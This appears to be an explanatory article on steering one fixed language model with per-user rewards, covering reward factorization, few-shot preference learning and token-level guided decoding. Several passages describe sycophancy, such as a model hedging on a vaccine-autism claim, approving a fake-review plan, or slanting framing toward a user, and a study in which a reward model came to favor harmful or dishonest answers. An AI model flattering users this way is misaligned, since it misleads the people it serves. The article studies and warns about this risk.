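# Steering one language model with a separate reward for each user, and the risk of sycophancy

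## What does it mean to steer one language model with a separate reward for each user?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies usually train one such model on the judgments of many people and then offer it to everyone. Steering that model with a separate reward for each user is a way to tailor its answers to different people without changing the model itself. The system learns from a person's choices between pairs of answers to give any answer a number, called the reward, that predicts how much this person would like it. When the model writes, the system uses the rewards to make some answers more likely and others less.

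One person may then get terse replies and another patient explanations from the same model. But people also like to be told they are right, and a reward learned from a user's preferences may favor agreement too. How serious this risk is depends on how the model produces text and where the reward is applied.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to Barolo's guide for researchers, *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", it might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students" and smaller probabilities to thousands of others. The system picks one token, adds it to the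 text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

A system that always takes the most probable token writes dull, repetitive text. One that draws at random from the raw probabilities picks an odd token fairly often, because the vocabulary holds so many of them, even though each is improbable. Most systems therefore reshape the probabilities before drawing. A setting called temperature, for instance, favors the most likely tokens when it is low and evens out the probabilities when it is high. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) splits decoding, the step from probabilities to a token, into transforming the distribution and then drawing from it. A reward can be applied during the transformation without changing the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training.

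A language model computes the probability of each token from the tokens before it. The product of a response's token probabilities is the probability of the whole response, so the model implicitly gives every possible response to a prompt some probability.

### How choices become a reward

A model that has only learned to predict web text makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, such a model, wrote "George W. Bush" and then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

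Lambert and Barolo both call a model at the earlier stage a "base model". Researchers who study steering often use the term more loosely, for any model that stays fixed while something else steers its output, which may already be a finished assistant.

Part of the further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People often cannot explain what makes an answer good, but they can choose between two answers, so RLHF uses their choices. Lambert describes three basic steps. Developers first teach the model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between responses and use them to train a reward model, usually a modified language model that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. Finally, they have the language model write many responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses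 become more likely.

To get from choices to numbers, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The left side is the probability that a person who sees prompt x prefers response y to response y′. On the right, r(x, y) is the reward of response y, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted split is 50–50. If the rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward is predicted to be preferred about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, about 95%. The predictions depend only on these differences, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change them. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

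In the last step of RLHF, developers subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They do this because the reward at best approximates what people want, and a model trained too hard to maximize it starts to produce text that reads badly despite scoring well. They measure the distance from the starting model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

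### What a pooled reward gives up

Ordinary RLHF combines everyone's choices into one dataset and learns a single reward from it, called a pooled reward. The final training step then uses that reward to adjust the model's weights, and every user gets the resulting model.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a small example to show the problem with a system that cannot tell users apart. Suppose a subjective question has two candidate answers, and 51% of users prefer one while 49% prefer the other. The system can always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time. Or it can give each answer as often as people prefer it, which leaves every user unhappy about half the time. Mixing is slightly worse on average, satisfying people 50.02% of the time (0.51² + 0.49²) rather than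 51%.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 51–49 split corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.04, so the pooled reward treats the two answers as nearly interchangeable. A population in which everyone was close to indifferent would produce the same gap, so the pooled choices don't show whether people disagree strongly or hardly care. Barreto and colleagues compare pooling to assuming a single user whose preferences are the average of everyone's, and in the example there may be no such user.

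They also give a general expression for the gain from knowing the user. If z is the probability that a particular user prefers the first answer, and E is the average over users, a system that must choose before it knows who is asking can satisfy at most max(E[z], 1 − E[z]) of requests. A system that chooses afterwards can satisfy up to E[max(z, 1 − z)], which is never lower. In the 51–49 case, if each user's taste is definite, the maximum rises from 51% to 100%. The two maximums are equal when all users lean the same way.

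This is an upper limit, though, because it assumes that the system knows each user's z exactly. A real system has to estimate z from a few choices and will sometimes get it wrong. Barreto and colleagues concede that where users agree, a reward model that tells them apart brings no benefit and may need more training examples to do as well as one that doesn't. How much people disagree has to be measured, and it will differ between tasks such as arithmetic and wedding speeches. There is some evidence that pooled rewards miss real differences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict what individual users prefer, and general-purpose reward models fell well short. Greater size did not help InternLM2, whose 20-billion-parameter version scored between 63% and 67%, while its 7-billion version scored between 66% and 75%.

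### One fixed model, many rewards

The alternative is to leave the base model alone and apply a different reward for each person when the system answers. The target is

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r_u(x, y))

Here x is the prompt, y is a complete response, and π_base(y | x) is the probability that the base model would write y without steering. The reward r_u(x, y) predicts how much user u would like y as an answer to x. In the work of Barreto and colleagues, it is a weighted sum of features that all users share, with a short list of weights for each person. The guidance strength β sets how strongly the reward can affect the output. The exponential function turns β times the reward into a positive multiplier, and the sign ∝ ("is proportional to") means that the results are then divided by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1. π(y | x) is the probability that the steered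 system gives user u the response y.

Suppose the base model would answer a question briefly with probability 0.4 and at length with probability 0.6. If a user's reward is 1 for the brief answer and 0 for the long one, then at β = 1 the brief answer's weight becomes 0.4 × 2.718 = 1.087, while the long answer's stays at 0.6. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the brief answer a probability of 64%. At β = 3, its probability is 93%. A user with the opposite rewards gets the long answer 80% of the time at β = 1. At β = 0, both users get the base model unchanged.

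This multiplication changes the odds between any two responses by a factor of exp(β × the gap between their rewards), so doubling the guidance strength β has the same effect as doubling every gap. A response that the base model would never write still has zero probability, however much the user would like it.

The formula predates personalization. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) sets it out as the exact solution of the RLHF problem described above, maximizing average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The widely used training method introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) also starts from it. In ordinary training, r is the pooled reward, and developers approximate the formula once for everybody by changing the weights. With a separate reward for each user, r gains the subscript u, and the system has to approximate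 the formula for each person while it answers. If both methods did this perfectly with the same reward, their text would follow the same distribution. Theory about RLHF is therefore a fair guide to what personal rewards will do, to the extent that the approximations are good. Approximation is necessary because nobody can list every possible response. Some systems adjust probabilities token by token, while others write several complete responses and return the one with the highest reward.

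(A warning for anyone who reads the literature: many authors write the exponent as r/β, as in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). A large β then means weak steering.)

### A user's reward and its neighbors

A reward can also belong to a context instead of a person. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people using a therapy chatbot, who may all want it to act as a helpful therapist at that moment, even if their other preferences differ. A school could likewise set a reward that favors hints over finished solutions for every pupil in a class. Replacing r_u with r_c, for a context c, barely changes the mathematics, but it changes who decides what counts as a good answer. The school's reward applies even to a pupil who would much rather have the solution, whereas a reward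 learned from that pupil's own choices would probably favor giving it. A context's reward can also differ from a user's reward because, as the survey notes, the same user may want different things on different occasions.

Other ways to personalize a model change different parts of the formula. Fine-tuning for a user changes π_base, often by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each person. *CARD* (2026) contrasts such adapters with methods that adjust a frozen model's output during generation. In-context personalization changes only x. The system adds a profile, stored memories or examples of the user's past choices to the prompt, so the base model computes its probabilities from text that describes the user. With a personal reward, the base model need not receive such a description, and the user's tastes affect the output only through the multiplier.

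Most of what researchers have measured about flattery in personalized assistants comes from personalizing the prompt, not the reward. For example, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave models people's conversation histories and memory profiles. A model given a profile that describes its user as conservative can slant an explanation without any reward for doing so. A personal reward doesn't use a profile this way, but it can also lead to slanted explanations if the user's choices favored them. Findings about prompts are therefore a reason to test personal rewards for flattery, but they don't show that personal rewards cause it.

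### Adaptation and sycophancy

If one user keeps choosing the shorter of two answers, the system learns to keep its answers short. If another user believes something false and keeps choosing answers that confirm it, the system learns to confirm it. The first case is adaptation and the second is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user when the facts or the situation call for correction, qualification or resistance. The formula doesn't distinguish between them, because in both cases the user liked some property of a response, the property earned a higher reward, and responses with that property became more likely.

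Agreement alone is therefore a poor test of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement and first sorts the user's claim under one of seven labels, including valid, invalid, unsupported ("Turmeric cures arthritis"), contested, and unverifiable ("My boss yelled at me today"). Confirming a valid claim is simply helpful. In one worked example, a user has read that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism. The sycophantic answer calls the picture "complex and still debated" and asks which aspect interests the user most, without ever saying that vaccines cause autism. The good answer states that scientific consensus rejects the link and that the original study was retracted for fraud.

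Sycophancy can also occur when the question isn't factual. In another example, a user's landlord ignored black mold for six months while the user's daughter developed breathing problems, and the user now plans to wreck the landlord's ratings from multiple accounts. Sympathy is appropriate, and a good answer expresses it while recommending a single honest review and warning against fake ones. A sycophantic answer goes from sympathizing to approving the plan.

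Shapira and colleagues use a narrower definition, which suits a mathematical treatment. A user's stance is the belief or position that a message states or implies. For example, "Why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?" implies a stance without stating it. The definition covers only prompts with a false stance, and a model's sycophancy is the average degree to which its responses endorse that stance. A wrong answer to a neutral question does not count, because it shows ignorance rather than deference. The definition's main drawback is that it also excludes the landlord's tenant.

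Jain and colleagues distinguish two forms of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is excessive affirmation of the user's claims, actions or self-image, and includes flattery. Perspective sycophancy is framing information from the user's viewpoint, with or without explicit agreement. For example, a news summary can lean left for a left-wing reader without containing a false statement or a compliment. One response may show both forms. They admit that deciding how much mirroring is "excessive" is a value judgment. That judgment is harder to make about framing than about a false claim.

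Even a preference about style can affect the substance of an answer. A user who likes short answers may, over time, get answers without caveats, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues count omitting a relevant concern as a form of sycophancy.

Barreto and colleagues, who argue for personal rewards, warn that these could reinforce existing views through sycophancy and contribute to echo chambers. They see the base model as a safeguard, because if everything it writes is accurate and ethical, choosing among its responses will mostly affect matters such as style. They are right if that condition holds, but it is demanding. Suppose the base model confirms a false claim 10% of the time, and a user's reward is 2 higher for confirming the claim than for correcting it. At β = 1, the steered system confirms the claim 45% of the time. If the base model confirmed it only once in a thousand answers, the steered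 system would do so less than 1% of the time.

Much therefore depends on the base model, what the reward learns from a user's choices, and how strongly the reward steers the model. Jain and colleagues ask how assistants in general can "personalize without amplifying sycophancy". For a reward learned from one person's choices, the question is whether the system can give that person the short answers they like and still tell them when they are wrong.

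## How can a system learn what one user prefers from a few choices?

Training an ordinary reward model takes thousands of choices between responses, and sometimes hundreds of thousands. Hardly anyone would make even a hundred to get better answers from a chatbot. A system that learns a separate reward for each user therefore has to learn mostly from other people's choices and only a little from the user's own.

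The main way to learn one user's preferences from a few choices is reward factorization, which splits a reward into a part that all users share and a short list of numbers for each person. In 2025, Barreto and colleagues and two other groups developed almost the same version of it. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) calls its version PReF, and *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from "low-rank reward modeling".

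### Shared features and personal weights

In all three versions, the reward that user u gives to response y for prompt x is

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers, called features, that describe the response and are the same for every user. The user weights w_u represent how much user u values each feature.

Suppose the only features are brevity and technical depth, and a user weights them 0.8 and 0.2. An answer that scores 1 for brevity and 0 for depth has a reward of 0.8, and one that scores 0 for brevity and 1 for depth has a reward of 0.2. Given this difference of 0.6, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the user will choose the short answer about 65% of the time. A user with the opposite weights would choose it about 35% of the time.

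To learn such a reward, developers first collect choices from many raters and label each choice with a rater ID, which can be anonymous. They then train the features and every rater's weights together to fit these choices. The features usually come from a language model whose last layer outputs d numbers instead of one. Finally, the developers freeze the features, so when a new user makes some choices, the system fits only that user's weights.

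The last step, fitting the weights, is easy once the features are fixed. It is logistic regression, a standard statistical method with no false optima to get stuck in, and it has to find perhaps six or thirty numbers instead of billions. Each choice gives evidence only about the weighted difference between the two responses' features. If the user in the example picks the short answer over the technical one, the system learns that brevity probably matters more to them than depth, but not whether they like both. A choice between two equally short answers would give no evidence about brevity.

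Training the features is harder, because the formula multiplies two unknowns. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the result varied a lot with the random starting point, so they start from a rough solution instead. They arrange the choices in a table of users against response pairs and extract its main patterns with a singular value decomposition. They also penalize large user weights.

The features aren't unique either. If we replace brevity and depth with "brevity plus depth" and "brevity minus depth", and change the user's weights from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.3), every prediction stays the same. So a learned feature doesn't have to match any named property, and could, for example, mix warmth with agreement. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label their features from the responses that scored highest and lowest on each. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness",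 which were close to the traits they had used to generate their data.

Bose and colleagues require the weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1, so a user can ignore a feature but can't dislike it. The other two groups allow negative weights. More features can describe finer tastes but require fitting more weights. With 40 choices from each new user, Shenfeld and colleagues gained little from using more than six features.

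### Many raters or many choices?

A developer with money for 10,000 choices can buy 100 from each of 100 raters or 10 from each of 1,000. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound that bears on this decision. It limits how far a reward model's average error on its training data can differ from its average error across the whole population of users. With m raters who each make n choices, and m large, the bound is roughly

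√( 2g · (A/n + B) / m )

The constant g depends only on how certain one wants to be that the bound holds. A measures how much the model's error varies across one person's choices, and B measures how much its average error varies from person to person.

The part of the expression that contains A is A/(mn), which stays the same however the developer divides a fixed total of mn choices among raters. The part that contains B is B/m, which shrinks only with more raters. If A and B are equal, going from 100 raters to 1,000 while keeping the total at 10,000 choices makes the bound about three times smaller. Collecting more choices from the original 100 raters would not reduce B/100, because those people may be unlike everyone else.

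The bound is smallest when each rater makes a single choice. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that this is hardly practical, and one choice can't determine a person's weights. To apply the bound to new users, they have to assume that the model collects a further batch of choices from each person and fits the weights to those. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, but in their experiments, predictions for new users did improve as the number of raters grew.

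### How many choices a new user has to make

For those experiments, Barreto and colleagues used simulated users. They defined 13 measures of a response, including its length, its number of adverbs and how many synonyms of the prompt's words it contains. Each simulated user likes or dislikes each measure, which makes 8,192 possible users. Simulated raters ranked the response pairs in UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 61,000 training examples. The researchers built the reward model from Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B and did not give it the 13 measures, so it had to learn its own features.

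After 10 choices from a new user, the model with 32 features predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. It did well with 30 choices and improved only slightly with more. Refitting only the last layer of a pooled reward model to each new user worked no better than leaving the model unchanged, which suggests that features learned without distinguishing between raters miss what the raters disagree about. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same 10 choices in a prompt, did no better than chance. Both models date from 2024, and a fondness for adverbs is an unusual preference to infer.

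These simulated users suit the method unusually well because their tastes are weighted sums of fixed features, as the method assumes, and they never choose by mistake. In a somewhat harder test, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as stand-ins for users, held out one at a time, and gave the system 50 of the held-out model's choices. Personal weights matched or beat the pooled reward in most cases. The researchers had first removed the examples on which nearly all the stand-ins agreed, so the result applies to questions on which people disagree.

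Shenfeld and colleagues had language models play the users. In their Attributes dataset, each of 84 users has two traits, such as preferring concise or informal answers. PReF's reward predicted new users' choices better than a pooled reward after about five choices, and a reward model trained from scratch for each user needed about 25 times as much data to do as well. They also compared PReF with two earlier methods. In Variational Preference Learning (VPL), a neural network condenses a user's past choices into a code that the reward model takes as input. PAL gives each user an ideal point and scores responses by their distance from it. After 5, 10 and 20 choices, PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85%, VPL 78%, 80% and 80%, and PAL 56%, 59% and 61%. (The paper describes these figures as win rates in one place and as a measure of ranking accuracy in another.)

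Another comparison tested PReF, which learns from users' choices, against personalization based on users' descriptions of what they want. It used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on conversations with 21 language models and wrote instructions for how they wanted a model to behave. Responses that followed these instructions were preferred to unpersonalized ones 62% of the time, while PReF's responses were preferred to unpersonalized ones 77% of the time after five choices and 80% after ten. However, a language model judged the responses on the participants' behalf, and most of the choices used to train the features were also synthetic.

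In a small test of PReF, 28 volunteers each saw 30 prompts and picked the better of two answers to each. The system learned each volunteer's preferences from the first 15 choices, using features from the synthetic Attributes data. For the other 15 prompts, volunteers chose between GPT-4o's ordinary response and a version adapted to them, without knowing about the switch. They preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%), so 15 choices were enough to produce answers that people liked better. But the test didn't include answers steered by a pooled reward, so some of the gain may have come from qualities that almost everyone likes.

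Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on three datasets, PersonalLLM, TL;DR and PRISM, and it predicted new users' choices better than the pooled reward, VPL and PAL on all of them. PersonalLLM has real prompts and responses but simulated users, whose tastes are mixtures of ten existing reward models. Each new user made 9 choices. TL;DR contains human judgments of summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers kept 40 of its annotators, used half of them to train the features, and took 50 choices from each of the rest. The PRISM result is the most striking, because an average of fewer than four choices per new user raised accuracy from 61% to 71%.

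Lee, Kweon and colleagues later got different results when they reran LoRe and PReF on these datasets to compare them with their own method (*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, 2026). The table gives the percentage of new users' choices that each reward predicted correctly.

| Dataset | Pooled, Bose and colleagues | LoRe, Bose and colleagues | Pooled, Lee and colleagues | LoRe, Lee and colleagues |
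|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 86.4 | 93.3 | 90.5 | 88.6 |
| PersonalLLM, similar users | 93.1 | 96.1 | 94.6 | 92.5 |
| TL;DR, 150 choices per training rater | 64.3 | 66.7 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| PRISM | 61.0 | 71.0 | 60.2 | 59.7 |

In the reruns, LoRe's ten-point advantage on PRISM disappears. PReF did worse still on the very diverse PersonalLLM users, predicting 94% of choices for people in the training data but only 81% for new ones, well below the pooled reward's accuracy. Bose and colleagues added one layer to an existing, frozen reward model, whereas Lee and colleagues retrained an entire small language model, which may explain part of the difference between their results. Both teams also found that their own method worked best, so independent tests are a better guide to how much these methods help. The published figures show that a few choices can be enough under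 favorable conditions, and that results depend heavily on those conditions.

### Choosing what to ask

If a user has picked the shorter answer five times in a row, a sixth choice between a short and a long answer will teach the system very little. PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, therefore uses the user's earlier choices to decide what to ask next. After each choice, it works out which sets of weights are still plausible and finds the direction in which they differ most. It then generates two responses that lie at opposite ends of that direction and asks the user to compare them. Fifteen choices made this way taught the system more than 40 choices between randomly selected pairs.

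*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) goes further with UserAlign, a system that doesn't learn features from other people. When a user asks a question, the system generates a pool of 20 texts or 40 images and describes each with numbers from an existing model. It finds the best candidate under its current estimate of the user's weights, then pairs it with the candidate that could beat it by the most under any weights it hasn't ruled out. The user picks one of the two. The system repeats this until no other candidate could be better than the leading one by more than a small margin, then returns the leading one.

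UserAlign learns quickly because it assumes that users never make mistakes. It discards all weights that contradict a user's choice, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model a choice only makes some weights less likely. Each choice therefore removes, on average, a large part of the remaining weights, but one careless click can rule out the user's true preferences for the rest of the session. Pădurean and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that people usually have clear and stable preferences during a short session about a single task.

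The test of UserAlign involved 960 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, some of whom played a persona while others followed their own taste. For people following their own taste on food questions, the answer UserAlign selected beat the model's default answer 79% of the time after 5 comparisons and 86% after 10. When the system asked about random pairs instead, the figures were 73% and 77%. An answer drawn at random from the pool beat the default 44% of the time. For images, UserAlign's advantage over random pairs after 20 comparisons was 3 points, which could easily be chance with 120 sessions per method. Its nine-point advantage on food after 10 comparisons is more convincing but still under two standard errors.

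These are high win rates for real people. But the user has to make ten comparisons to get one answer, and UserAlign starts again with the next question. Reward factorization needs a similar number of choices but can reuse them for later questions.

### Keeping track of what the system doesn't know

A system might estimate a user's weights as (0.8, 0.2) after three choices or after three hundred. The estimate from three choices could be badly wrong, but the weights alone don't indicate this. Lee and colleagues designed variational reward factorization to keep track of this uncertainty.

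The method represents a user as a cloud in an abstract space, where the center is the user's estimated taste and the width is the uncertainty. A neural network turns each of the user's choices into a small cloud, and the system combines these into the user's cloud, giving narrower ones more weight. Each shared feature also has a cloud in this space, and features whose clouds are closer to the user's get more weight. The system doesn't have to fit anything for a new user, so adapting takes under a millisecond instead of around a tenth of a second.

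The predictions also become more cautious when the features pull in different directions. Lee and colleagues replace the Bradley–Terry probability σ(μ) with

σ( μ / √(1 + πs²/8) )

where μ is the difference in reward between two responses and s² is the variance of the feature differences under the user's weights. In the example with brevity and depth, μ is 0.6 and s² is 0.64, so the predicted preference for the short answer falls from 65% to 63%. If the user cared only about brevity, s² would be zero and the formula would change nothing.

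For new users, this method predicted 95.1% of choices among the very diverse PersonalLLM users, against 90.5% for the pooled reward. On PRISM, the figures were 61.6% and 60.2%. Calibration improved more clearly. A model is well calibrated if the things it predicts with 70% probability happen 70% of the time. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies shrank from 8.4 points with the pooled reward to 2.7, though in one of the two TL;DR settings the gap grew slightly.

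It's less clear that the method measures the right kind of uncertainty. The rule for combining clouds makes the user's cloud narrower with every choice, even when the choices contradict each other. And s² is large for anyone who values several features, even if the system has already learned their tastes well.

In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) put examples of choices into the reward model's prompt instead of using user weights. This resembles in-context personalization, except that the base model never has to see the examples. For each response, the reward model outputs a utility and a confidence. The difference in utility between two responses gives the expected probability μ that the first is better, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The two confidences add up to a number τ. Together, μ and τ define a Beta distribution over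 the possible values of that probability, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.65 and τ is 4, the distribution has a standard deviation of 0.21, so the true probability could well be below one half. If τ is 40, the standard deviation is 0.07.

During training, a penalty pulls this curve toward a flat one, and the pull weakens as the number of examples grows. With Hong and colleagues' preferred settings, the loss on a training pair is lowest at a predicted probability of 92% when the prompt contains one example and 99% when it contains eight. The model thus learns to make less confident predictions when it has fewer examples. Removing the penalty made its calibration clearly worse.

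On RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. A conventional reward model scored 70.2% without any examples, so adapting to them brought almost no gain on ordinary preferences. Adapting makes a larger difference when the examples express an unusual preference. Hong and colleagues reversed the labels in tests of safety and honesty, so that the examples favored the more harmful or dishonest response. With enough examples, the reward model also favored that kind of response in up to 89% of new pairs.

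None of these tests used an individual's choices. The examples in each prompt came from one dataset and shared one criterion, such as harmlessness. One person's choices about recipes, work emails and politics would be much less uniform.

### When differences between users help

In the tests by Bose and colleagues, LoRe beat the pooled reward by 7 points for the PersonalLLM users with the most diverse tastes and by 3 points for those with the most similar tastes. But differences between users also affect whether a system can learn the shared features.

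*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) analyzes this mathematically. If every rater gives brevity and depth equal weight, their choices depend only on the sum of the two, and the system can't learn from any amount of data that they are separate features. If some raters lean toward brevity and others toward depth, the system can tell the two features apart. In general, the raters' weights must cover every direction in the space of features that could change which response is best for someone. Weights that span the whole space guarantee this, but that requires at least as many raters as features.

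Kang measures success by regret, the reward that users lose when the system's top choice isn't the best one for them. If the diversity condition holds, the total regret of a simple method that always acts on its current best estimate stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If the condition fails, the worst-case total regret of every method in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

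The theorem needs strong assumptions. The users form a fixed, finite set, their rewards are weighted sums of shared features, and each user's best response beats the runner-up by some minimum margin. The last assumption excludes close calls, which may be common in matters of taste. The experiments are simulations with numerical stand-ins for responses. Some studies find that personal rewards beat pooled ones and others find that they don't, and Kang presents the work partly as a response to this conflict. The theorem suggests that a lack of diversity could explain the negative findings, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

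The bound from Barreto and colleagues supports recruiting more raters. Kang's result also shows that even a thousand raters with the same outlook would leave parts of the feature space unexplored.

All of this assumes that developers know which choices came from the same person, but many datasets lack that information, often for privacy. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, try to learn preferences without it. For each recorded choice, they subtract the numerical description of the rejected option from that of the chosen one. They then apply principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most, to these differences to get a set of preference directions. They include both each direction and its reverse, since one person may like what another dislikes. A new user's weight for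 a direction is proportional to the average probability (a geometric mean) that the direction assigns to that user's choices.

Kalra and colleagues report that their method predicted preferences more accurately than VPL, but their tests involved simulated driving, a robot arm, a humanoid and a kitchen, not text. They took the idea from a 2025 method called decomposed reward models, which applied it to the internal representations of language models. A weakness of the idea is that the directions in which choices vary most may not be the ones on which people disagree. For example, answers can differ greatly in accuracy even if every rater prefers the accurate one.

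### What the choices leave out

A choice records which of two responses a user preferred, but not why. If the shorter answer also agreed with the user, the choice is evidence of a preference for brevity and of a preference for agreement, and only other comparisons can separate the two. The system can't learn a preference for something that the features don't capture.

Choices are also weak evidence of how much a person cares. The Bradley–Terry model assigns larger weights when choices are more consistent. Someone who always picks the shorter answer but hardly cares about length can therefore get a larger weight for brevity than someone who cares a great deal but picks the shorter answer four times out of five. The system multiplies these weights by the guidance strength when it steers the model, so it may steer more strongly for the user who cares less. Penalties on large weights limit this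 effect, as does LoRe's rule that the weights add up to 1.

Reward factorization gives each person a single set of weights for all occasions. The features depend on the prompt as well as the response, so a feature could reward brevity only when the question is simple. But if a user wants brief answers at work and long ones at home, and nothing in the prompt reveals where they are, one set of weights can't represent both preferences. UserAlign avoids this problem by asking the user again each time. Lee and colleagues leave adaptation to different contexts, and to tastes that change over time, for future work.

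The standard fitting procedure also gives a choice from last year the same influence as one from this morning. Most of the tests couldn't have exposed this problem because they used simulated users, whose tastes don't change. Suppose a beginning programmer chooses the longer explanation 15 times and then, having learned the subject, chooses the shorter one 15 times in similar comparisons. The fitted weight for brevity will be close to zero, so the system will treat this user as indifferent to length, just as a pooled reward does with two people who want opposite things.

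## How does a reward change the text as it is generated?

Once a system has estimated a user's weights, it can compute that user's reward for any finished response. But to steer the model token by token, it needs a reward while the response is still only a few words long.

### Adjusting one token at a time

An early token-by-token method is ARGS, short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, which Khanov, Burapacheep and Li introduced in *ARGS* (2024). At each step, the system takes the base model's k most probable next tokens, appends each one to the text so far, and has a reward model score the result. Every candidate token v then gets a combined score:

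score(v) = log π_base(v | x, y₍<t₎) + λ · r(x, y₍<t₎, v)

Here x is the prompt, y₍<t₎ is the text written so far, and λ is the guidance strength. The system either picks the token with the highest score or draws one at random with probability proportional to exp(score), which equals the base probability times exp(λ × reward).

Suppose a user who likes short answers asks a question, and the three most probable first tokens are "In", "Briefly" and "Well".

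| First token | Base probability | Reward | Probability at λ = 0.5 | Probability at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | 0.45 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Briefly | 0.30 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Well | 0.25 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

At λ = 1, the multipliers are 0.61, 2.72 and 1, so the three tokens get weights of 0.273, 0.815 and 0.25. Dividing by their sum, 1.338, gives the last column. "Well" becomes less likely even though its reward is zero, because "Briefly" takes a larger share of the probability. A system that always picks the highest-scoring token would start with "In" without guidance and switch to "Briefly" once λ passed 0.27. The base model then continues from "Briefly", which makes a short answer more likely even if the reward has no further effect.

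Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on HH-RLHF, a dataset of people's choices between assistant responses. GPT-4 rated the guided response as at least as good as the ordinary one 64% of the time. The average reward rose by 20%, but it was measured with the same reward model that had guided the text. As λ increased, the average reward rose and then fell, and the text became less coherent. Khanov and colleagues suspect that strong guidance favors tokens that score well immediately but make the response as a whole worse. Considering 40 candidate tokens instead of 10 made little difference.

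According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), token-level methods still follow this rule and differ mainly in how they define or approximate r.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

ARGS uses an ordinary reward model, trained only on comparisons of complete responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a model can give unfinished text any reward and still fit its training data perfectly. It could, for example, give every unfinished response a reward of zero and add the whole reward at the last token, so the guidance would have no effect until the response was almost over. A real reward model is unlikely to be this extreme, but its training does not prevent it.

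To fix this, they also train the reward model on the beginnings of responses. They cut both responses in a comparison to the same length and train the model to prefer the beginning of the one people preferred. These labels are crude, since a bad answer can start well. With enough data, though, the difference in reward between two beginnings predicts how often people prefer a response that starts one way to a response that starts the other way. On summaries of Reddit posts, this raised the average reward from 1.57 with ARGS to 2.36, close to the 2.41 of a model trained by reinforcement learning. On dialogue, the gain was within the margin of error. A separate reward model scored the responses, so these results are more trustworthy than the earlier figures for ARGS.

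To follow the formula for whole responses exactly, the system would have to multiply each token's probability by the average of exp(β × reward) over everything the base model might write after that token. This average is the correct score for the unfinished text, but the system can't compute it because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with their length.

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the average reward of the continuations. It calls this average the value of the unfinished text and trains a separate scorer to estimate it. One way to train the scorer is to let the base model finish many responses, compute their rewards, and teach the scorer to predict each final reward from every earlier point in the response. Another is to train the score at each point to match the average score one token later, working back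 from the rewards of finished responses.

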